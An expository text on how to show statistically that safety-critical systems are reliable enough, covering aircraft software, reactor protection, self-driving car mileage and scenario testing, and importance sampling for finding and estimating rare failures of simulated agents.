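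### Combining kinds of evidence

A good record on earlier projects is one possible source of confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%. Success means that the product reached the required reliability, which is hard to establish, and the calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such a record with a test that had no failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

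Redundancy looks more powerful. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a majority vote decides each output. If three versions fail independently, each on one run in a million, at least two will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. Short tests of each version could then support a very strong claim about the whole system.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Hatton later calculated from the same data that three voting versions improved on a single version by a factor of 5 to 9 on average. If failures were independent, the average failure rate of 0.0007 would imply a factor of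 nearly 500. Redundancy therefore helps, but testers can measure how much it helps a particular aircraft only by waiting for versions to fail together, which again requires the original test times.

### Arguing that software is perfect

Some researchers tried to avoid having to estimate tiny failure rates by estimating the probability that a program has no faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Bertolino and Strigini illustrate the appeal of this approach with a program that runs 20 times a second for ten years. Its failure rate per run must be well below 10⁻¹¹ for it to have a 99% chance of no failure in that time. A 99% probability of perfection would give the same assurance.

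Tests support a claim of perfection only if a faulty program would probably have failed them. Testers can estimate that probability for large programs whose past faults they have studied. It is much harder to estimate for small, excellent programs, the ones most likely to be perfect, because testers have seen few of their faults. Making faults easier to trigger makes a clean test more convincing, but any fault the tests miss is then more likely to cause a failure in use, unless testers detect errors inside the program without letting them affect its output.

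Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a use for an imperfect claim of perfection. Consider two safety systems, either of which can shut down a reactor. System A is complex and sometimes fails, while system B is simple enough that it may be perfect. If B is perfect, the reactor is always safe. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then at most

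probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect.

With values of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The multiplication requires known values, but it doesn't require the two systems to fail independently. An assessor who is wrong about one value may be wrong about the other for the same reason.

The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is simpler and does not rely on software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), describe how experts could not agree that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000, a target that could be tested, would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could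 be made for the backup. Regulators accepted this figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and later testing on representative demands supported it with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues also helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about any prior belief an expert has not stated.

### Proof and the service record

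Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification for every input, including those no test would reach. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that proofs can contain errors and that even a correct proof does not show whether the specification suits the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but not to remove the doubt about specifications.

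Daniels and Tudor think the situation has improved since then. They report a 2018 trial on automotive designs containing 48 planted errors. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48, but the tool based on formal methods was much faster, in one case taking 10 hours instead of 52. It also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes that tool. Testers also can't learn much from planted errors about how many unplanned ones remain.

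Their stronger evidence is the service record. In nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed in an accident attributed to software developed under DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, failing to meet its requirements. This is impressive, but it does not demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets. At nine hours a day each, that fleet would need more than 30 years to fly three billion hours, and its aircraft run many different programs. The record also came after the decisions to let the aircraft fly.

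It leaves out accidents in which software did what its requirements said and the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 among these. After a sensor failed, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down, as specified. The software would have passed a test or proof that compared it with its requirements.

Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical models of software failure because a program's memory and surroundings change between runs. Littlewood and Strigini had already defended the use of probability against similar criticism in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Engineers who disagree about which practices make accidents rarer are disagreeing about probabilities, whether or not they calculate them.

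Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their main conclusion but rejected the fixed limits that others had read into it, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They argued that how much reliability anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to the test equipment and whatever judged the results. Requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system 100 times as reliable as Sizewell B's. They were most disappointed that people had learned so little about whether recommended practices work. For example, engineers were proving more properties of their programs, but nobody was recording how often a proved property turned out to be false.

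## Self-driving cars: test miles against chosen scenarios

The benchmark for a self-driving car is less strict than the target for aircraft software, because human drivers have fatal crashes fairly often. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 2.7 deaths in ten million hours, or 270 times aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Developers can also test cars on public roads and count the crashes.

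### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They began with the zero-failure bound, under which a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

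Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, because the test must tell two small rates apart. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the number of miles needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))².

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring the fleet safer when it only matches human drivers. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, the test requires 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. A 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

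Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

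These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

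| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The record is now large enough to judge all three outcomes. The fleet had only three serious crashes, but chance can't explain the gap with human drivers, because the fleet's expected number over the same distance is, with 95% confidence, no more than about nine. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

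Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the distance it has driven. Even if no one had died, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than that rate. The distance needed to show that the cars are safer depends on how much safer they are. If they reduce deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing a significant improvement. If they reduce deaths by 20%, it would still take 11 billion.

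The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has checked an earlier part of Waymo's record. Companies must report minor collisions that drivers usually don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, which was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, but the agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on how Waymo classifies crashes.

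The choice of benchmark also matters for deaths. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is twice the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash instead of every death. Using it would roughly halve the test miles needed.

### How easy miles distort the count

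Crash rates vary greatly from place to place. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An average driver who moved from San Francisco to Phoenix would seem 71% safer without driving any better. A company could also seem safer by testing where crash rates are low and comparing its own rate with a national average.

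Waymo reduces this distortion by weighting the human rates according to where its cars drive. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and the missing adjustment may make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so they don't show how the cars would do on a freeway or in heavy snow.

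Waymo raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that new cars with automatic emergency braking are bound to do better than a human-driven fleet that includes old ones. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which injury claims were 90% lower for its cars than for recent models, and 92% lower when the comparison included older cars.

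Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. But empty cars don't explain why airbag crashes also fell, by 82%, since an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Software changes and safety drivers

RAND's calculation, like any zero-failure bound, assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini noted in a mailing-list message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions. Most of the miles come from recent versions because the fleet has grown quickly, but the newest version always has the shortest record.

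Waymo's software update for school buses may not have fixed the fault it was meant to fix. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. It said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, so the fleet's crash rate could keep improving while this fault remained.

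Before a company runs its cars without a driver, a trained safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something seems wrong. These takeovers are called disengagements. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why disengagements are a poor measure of safety, even though they are much more frequent than crashes and so seem a quicker way to measure progress. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and a driver who misses a real danger records nothing if luck prevents a crash. As the car improves, the driver may also trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because supervision got worse. A company judged by this number also has a reason to discourage takeovers.

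The crash record also omits crashes that a safety driver prevented. A developer can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on the simulator. Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't have this problem because no one was at the wheel, although remote staff can advise the cars.

### Giving credit for what is known beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything an assessor knows about a car before testing. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but few assessors could justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only part of a prior and uses the worst case for the rest.

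The assessor states their confidence, θ, that the probability of a fatal failure per mile is no higher than the developers' engineering goal, ε. They also state a lower limit for what they believe the probability could be, because even perfect software could not prevent some accidents, such as those from a burst tyre. They then ask how confident to be, after n miles without a death, that the probability is no higher than some less demanding bound, p.

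Many priors fit the two beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in p. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie between ε and p, where the claim would still be true, so the worst prior puts all of it above p. It goes only just above, because a car that is slightly worse than claimed is the hardest to expose by testing. The share θ goes exactly at ε, since among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. The confidence in p is then at least

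θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and testing must support the claim that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation requires 275 million.

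The first assessor needed fewer miles because they were already 90% sure that the car was far safer than necessary. The 69 million miles then raised confidence in a much weaker claim to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a strong belief could rest on a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they leave open how to justify it. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor's only stated belief about rates below the goal is the floor.

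Deaths during the test greatly increase the mileage the method requires. If there have been 43 and the company wants to claim a fatality rate 20% below the human one, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles. The conservative one requires 79 billion, even if the company starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal. The worst prior now assigns that 90% to the lowest failure rate considered possible, which is one fatal failure in 10¹⁵ miles in Zhao and colleagues' example. A car that safe would almost never have 43 fatal failures, so the deaths are strong evidence against the belief that it met its goal.

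Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. This is because the assessor believes only that the new version is no worse than the old one, and has no separate belief that it meets the engineering goal.

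### The dispute over chosen scenarios

Before release, most developers supplement mileage with scenario-based testing, in which they put the car into situations they expect to be difficult, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They use a simulator or a test track, so they can run these situations thousands of times without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

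This is good evidence about the kinds of crash that people cause, but weaker evidence about mistakes only a computer would make, because a collection of human crashes contains none of them.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that scenario tests don't tell a developer how much risk remains. A car may pass every scenario on a list, but the list has no failure rate. To get one, the developer must know how often each type of scenario occurs in real driving:

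failure rate = sum over all types of (failure rate within the type × share of driving).

A car that fails half of its tests in one type of scenario may be safer than a car that fails 1% of its tests in another, if the first type almost never occurs on the road. The frequency of each type is hard to estimate, and it changes with roadworks, new roads and new cities. Within each type, the developer must also sample situations in the proportions in which they occur in real driving, or correct the results for the difference.

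Whether chosen scenarios are better for finding faults depends on where the faults are. Suppose a developer divides driving into 100 types of scenario and can run 1,000 tests. The car has one fault, which affects one type and causes a failure in 1 in 10,000 scenarios overall. The table compares ten tests of each type with 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from ordinary driving.

| Where the fault lies | Chance that ten tests of each type find it | Chance that 1,000 random scenarios find it |
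|---|---|---|
| A rare type, 0.1% of driving, where the car fails 10% of the time | 65% | 10% |
| A common type, 10% of driving, where the car fails 0.1% of the time | 1% | 10% |

Dividing the tests equally helps when the faulty type makes up less than 1% of driving, its share of the tests here, and hurts when it makes up more.

A car with more repaired faults is also not always safer. Fixing fifty of the 5,000-year faults in Adams's data would prevent one failure every 100 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent twenty over the same period. Testers who search for unusual situations may find the rare faults but miss the frequent one.

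This argument is about averages, though, and a large fleet accumulates years of driving quickly. Infobae puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars. If they all ran around the clock, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of driving would appear about four times in five years. If it could kill someone each time, it would be worth finding in advance, even though mileage testing would probably miss it.

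Both sides also have to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether its failure rate is within a stated margin of the rate on real roads. In their invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The samples are too small to show with 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, so the simulator fails the check. The check is of little use for fatal crashes, because a small sample of real driving will usually contain none, and the rate from a simulator that never produces one will seem to match.

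### Dangerous traffic with an unbiased estimate

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They kept the mix of ordinary driving as the reference but trained the surrounding traffic to produce dangerous encounters more often. In their simulation, the other cars mostly behave like human drivers in recorded traffic, but at critical moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something risky, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

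Dangerous events are rare in driving, so the network learned nothing from most of the data and was hard to train. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, hence "dense" in the title. The network could then learn which manoeuvres lead to crashes.

A raw count of crashes in such traffic would greatly overstate the danger. Feng and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives each crash less weight the more the network had raised that crash's probability. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

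They tried the method with a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one, feeding the car simulated traffic as it drove. They reported that the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the same speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But they measured the speed-up for crashes in particular road settings, not for deaths across all driving.

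The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the traffic model. If real drivers sometimes do things that have zero probability in the model, weighting cannot account for the resulting crashes. The same is true of crashes involving snow, unusual vehicles or sensor faults that the simulation leaves out.

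## Simulated drivers and walkers: searching for failures and still estimating their rate

Feng and colleagues could estimate a crash rate from staged crashes because they knew how much more likely they had made each one and could correct for it. The same correction works wherever testers choose the test conditions and know how often those conditions occur in use. Researchers at Google's DeepMind had already combined this correction with an adversarial search that learned where to look for failures from earlier, weaker versions of the system.

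Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of agent, programs that learn by trial and error to act in a simulated world. One drove a car round a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell. Each run, or episode, began with a randomly drawn track shape or humanoid pose, and the distribution of these starting conditions served as the operating distribution.

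### The cost of random tests

The humanoid agents trained for just under 300,000 episodes. Of the five that the researchers tested, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, testers running random episodes would take 77 hours on average to see one fall. For a 95% chance of seeing one, they would need about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the agents trained for. Developers often test for much less time than they train, so they would often see no falls.

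Statisticians already had methods that move tests step by step towards failures. Many of these need a score for how close each test came to failing, so that testers can look for near misses first and then for more serious ones. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed, and the finished agent failed too rarely to provide many examples.

### Learning from weaker versions

The researchers already had training records from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often. They used these records to train a failure predictor, a neural network that takes a starting condition and estimates the probability that the agent will fail from it. For the humanoid, they used the last 200,000 training episodes and left out the beginning, when it fell constantly. The network also received a number indicating how far training had progressed, so it could account for the agent's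 improvement.

To find a failure, they drew 10,000 poses at random, scored them all with the predictor, and ran the agent only from the riskiest pose. If the agent didn't fall, they drew another 10,000. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time. Scoring a starting condition takes far less computation than simulating an episode. Drawing fresh random batches also gave them some variety. They did not search for the highest possible score because it could be hard to find and the predictor might be wrong there.

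| Median episodes needed to find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving across five agents | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The time saved was smaller because the predictor took time to train. For the humanoid, the average time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to 76 minutes including training, which is 61 times faster. For driving, the search was 27 times faster including training. Larger batches helped further. With 100,000 poses per batch, the median humanoid search took only 11 episodes.

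The researchers also tried rerunning the starting poses that had caused failures in training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those poses, so the researchers had to go back to random testing. The predictor does better because it can also pick out new poses that resemble the old failures.

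### From a failure to a failure rate

The search chose the riskiest of every 10,000 poses, so its result of one fall in 33 episodes is almost no guide to how often the humanoid falls in use. The researchers used importance sampling to estimate that rate.

Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in the operating distribution, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails from it. The failure rate is

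p = Σ P(x) f(x),

summed over all starting conditions. The tester draws from a proposal distribution instead, which gives x the probability Q(x). After each test, the tester records C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 for a pass, and multiplies it by the weight

w(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x).

If the proposal makes a condition ten times as likely as it is in use, a failure from it counts for a tenth. The estimate is the average of the weighted results over n tests:

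p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ.

To see why this is unbiased, take the expected value of one weighted result. The tester draws x with probability Q(x), the agent then fails with probability f(x), and the failure counts for P(x) ÷ Q(x). The expected value is therefore

Σ Q(x) × (P(x) ÷ Q(x)) × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p.

The proposal Q cancels in the expected value, so the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, even if the predictor is poor. This holds as long as Q gives some probability to every condition from which the agent can fail. A single estimate can still be far from the truth if the weighted results vary a lot.

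The variance of one weighted result is

Σ P(x)² f(x) ÷ Q(x) − p².

Uesato and colleagues prove this is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). The square root keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Suppose two poses are equally common, and the humanoid always falls from the first but falls only once in 100 tries from the second. The best proposal draws the first pose ten times as often as the second. A proposal that followed the failure probabilities themselves would draw the first 100 times as often. A rare fall from the second pose would then count 100 times as much as a fall from the first and could swing the estimate.

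Nobody knows f(x), so the researchers used the predictor's score in its place. They drew starting conditions from the operating distribution, kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its score, and discarded the rest without running the agent. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't affect the estimate, because the number cancels in the weights, so the predictor only needs to get the relative risks roughly right.

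Getting an estimate with a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to include every weakness that contributes much to the rate, while a search can succeed by exploiting the same one repeatedly.

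The estimates were still useful for choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those. With importance sampling, the tester could pick a version that failed less than a third as often. The failure rate sometimes rose during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

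### A worked example

The system in the earlier example fails 10% of the time on an unusual 0.1% of its inputs and never on the rest, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests, half of them on the unusual inputs. These inputs make up 0.001 of use and 0.5 of the tests, so each has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.

The 500 tests there produce about 50 failures. The other 500, on ordinary inputs, produce none. The estimate is

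50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Chance would move the estimate by more than 27% in only about one run in 20. Random testing would need about 500,000 tests to be as precise.

### Failures outside the proposal

Suppose the system also fails 30% of the time on a different 0.1% of inputs, which raises the true rate to 4 in 10,000. If the proposal gives this second group zero probability, the tests still produce about 50 failures and the estimate is still 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate.

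The tester could not tell from the results that anything was wrong. The margin of error is calculated from the scatter of the weighted results, which has not changed, so it is still about 27%. Checking the average weight would not reveal the problem either. The weights average 1 when the proposal covers every input and 0.999 here, but chance alone typically moves the average of 1,000 such weights by 0.03, which is enough to hide the difference.

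Giving a group of cases a small probability of being sampled may be little better than giving it none. Suppose the 500 "ordinary" tests include the second group at its natural frequency. They will produce an average of 0.15 failures from that group. In 86% of runs they produce none, and the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000. In most of the remaining runs they produce one, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 10,000, five times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but hardly any of them is close to the true rate.

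Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that a proposal can mislead testers in this way even if it gives every input some probability. In their example, the input is a number drawn from a standard bell curve and the system fails at both extremes, but the proposal is centred on the right-hand extreme. Suppose the system fails above 4 and below −3.5. Failures on the left are about seven times as common in use, yet a proposal centred on 4 would produce a left-hand failure only about three times in 100 trillion tests. With any realistic number of tests, the estimated failure rate would be about an eighth of the true rate, and its measured error would look acceptable.

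They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure and perhaps some passes, then estimate the probability of the whole region. The guarantee holds only if making a failing condition more extreme never makes it safe.

Other papers report the same problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example in which a proposal that adjusted itself step by step missed one of three failure regions. A proposal that drew extreme inputs more often was more likely to find it. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses uniform sampling by default, partly because weighting cannot correct for cases the tester never draws. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the problem for language models.

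Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposals covered the failures well, since badly neglecting one type would have made the estimates vary widely. They had good evidence for this because they had separately measured the true rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Testers who need importance sampling will not have such a measurement. The researchers acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some conditions, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate.

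A suggested safeguard is to run random tests alongside the targeted ones and use the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. It helps when the predictor missed fairly common failures, but the random tests will also miss the rare ones.

### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails from roughly the same starting conditions as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which

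probability of failure = difficulty of the starting condition × weakness of the agent.

If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, researchers can learn which conditions are difficult from about a hundredth as many episodes. They do not need to know the exact ratio between the two failure rates, because they assume it is the same for every condition. The researchers don't expect real agents to fit this assumption exactly, and they say the method is not enough if the final agent's failures are nothing like the earlier ones.

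Their results show that the assumption held well enough for these two agents, but evidence from other systems is more mixed. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, point out that as a system improves, some failures disappear and others occur under a narrower range of conditions. They trained programs to provoke failures in simulated grid worlds and cars. Programs that reused what they had learned from an earlier system often ended up worse than programs that started from scratch. Reuse worked better when the program could also learn, for each situation, whether to rely on the old knowledge.

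Retraining can also create failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) retrained the controller of a simulated four-legged robot. They compared it with the original in about 120,000 matched runs, in which difficult terrain was over-represented. The retrained controller succeeded in 681 runs that the original had failed, but failed in 335 that the original had completed.

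In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how language-model agents' mistakes shift during training from coarse ones to subtle ones that are hard to locate. They gave agents a critic, a second model that comments on each attempt. When they stopped updating the critic, its comments became less useful as the agent improved. A failure predictor trained on old versions of a system could go out of date for the same reason.

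A failure that only the strong version has is the most dangerous kind. The predictor has no examples of it and may score it as safe, so both the search and the estimate would probably miss it. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that gives higher scores to poses unlike any in its training data. This doesn't help when the new failure starts from a familiar pose that the weaker versions handled well.

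### Mapping the failures of the finished system

Testers can avoid relying on old versions by learning from the finished system as they test it. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure each time the network missed the runway.

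After each round of tests, the method fitted a surrogate model, a statistical substitute that takes little compute and predicts where the network fails and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then used the surrogate to choose three new tests. The first explored where the surrogate was least certain, the second refined the predicted boundary between passes and failures, and the third sampled from the predicted failures. All three choices favoured conditions that are likely in real flights, but this preference weakened over time for the first two.

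In 999 tests they found 571 failures, where random testing would have found about six. They estimated the failure rate at 0.58%. Nobody knows the true rate for this network, so they checked the method on artificial problems with known answers. One had two separate failure regions and allowed 90 tests:

| How the surrogate chose tests | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
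| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The way of choosing tests that found the most failures gave a poor estimate, because it selected tests whose failures were already predictable. Exploratory tests found few failures but led to an accurate map.

For systems that always respond the same way to the same input, Moss and colleagues calculate the final failure rate from the map by adding up the operating probability of the conditions where the surrogate predicts failure. This needs very few real tests, but any mistake in the map directly affects the estimate, and weighting cannot remove it. The approach is also easiest with few input conditions, and Moss and colleagues used two.

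### Find, target and certify

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, added a guarantee that holds for a finite number of tests. They start with a set of conditions that engineers have calculated to be safe using a simplified model, then estimate how often the system fails within that set in a more realistic simulator. DNV, an assurance company that took part in the work, describes the method as "find, target, certify" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

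One example is a car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. The engineers' calculation assumes hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, but in the simulated tests the car brakes at only 3. About 0.85% of the supposedly safe combinations then end in a collision, and the collisions lie in a small area near the edge of that set.

To find the failures, the researchers fit a surrogate model. They run most new tests near the predicted boundary and some at random, then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures.

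To target them, they draw a share α of the tests from inside the shape and the rest from the operating distribution, so failures outside the shape can still turn up. This proposal is called a defensive mixture. It draws every condition at least 1 − α times as often as it occurs in use, so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 when half the tests are targeted.

To certify the system, they run N tests from the mixture and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate:

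p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)).

Here p̂ is the weighted estimate, V the variance of the weighted results, W the largest possible weight, and β the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The second term is small if the targeting works well and the results vary little. The third term allows for heavily weighted failures that the tests may have missed, and it depends only on W, β and the number of tests.

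That allowance makes the bound much looser. In the worked example, with 1,000 tests, half of them targeted, and 95% confidence, the three terms are about 0.0001, 0.00004 and 0.017, so the bound is 1.7%, although the estimate is 0.01%. A thousand random tests without a failure would give a tighter bound of 0.3%. But the 1.7% bound remains valid if the second group of failures exists and the tests miss it, while the estimate alone would be badly wrong.

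Targeting reduces the number of tests needed when testers want a bound close to the true rate. To certify that the rate in the example is below 2 in 10,000, they would need about 180,000 tests from the mixture, but typically only about 60,000 random tests. To certify that it is below 1.1 in 10,000, they would need about 1.9 million tests from the mixture or about 3 million random tests. When targeting works very well, doubling the number of tests roughly halves the gap between the bound and the true rate, whereas random testing needs about four times as many tests to halve it.

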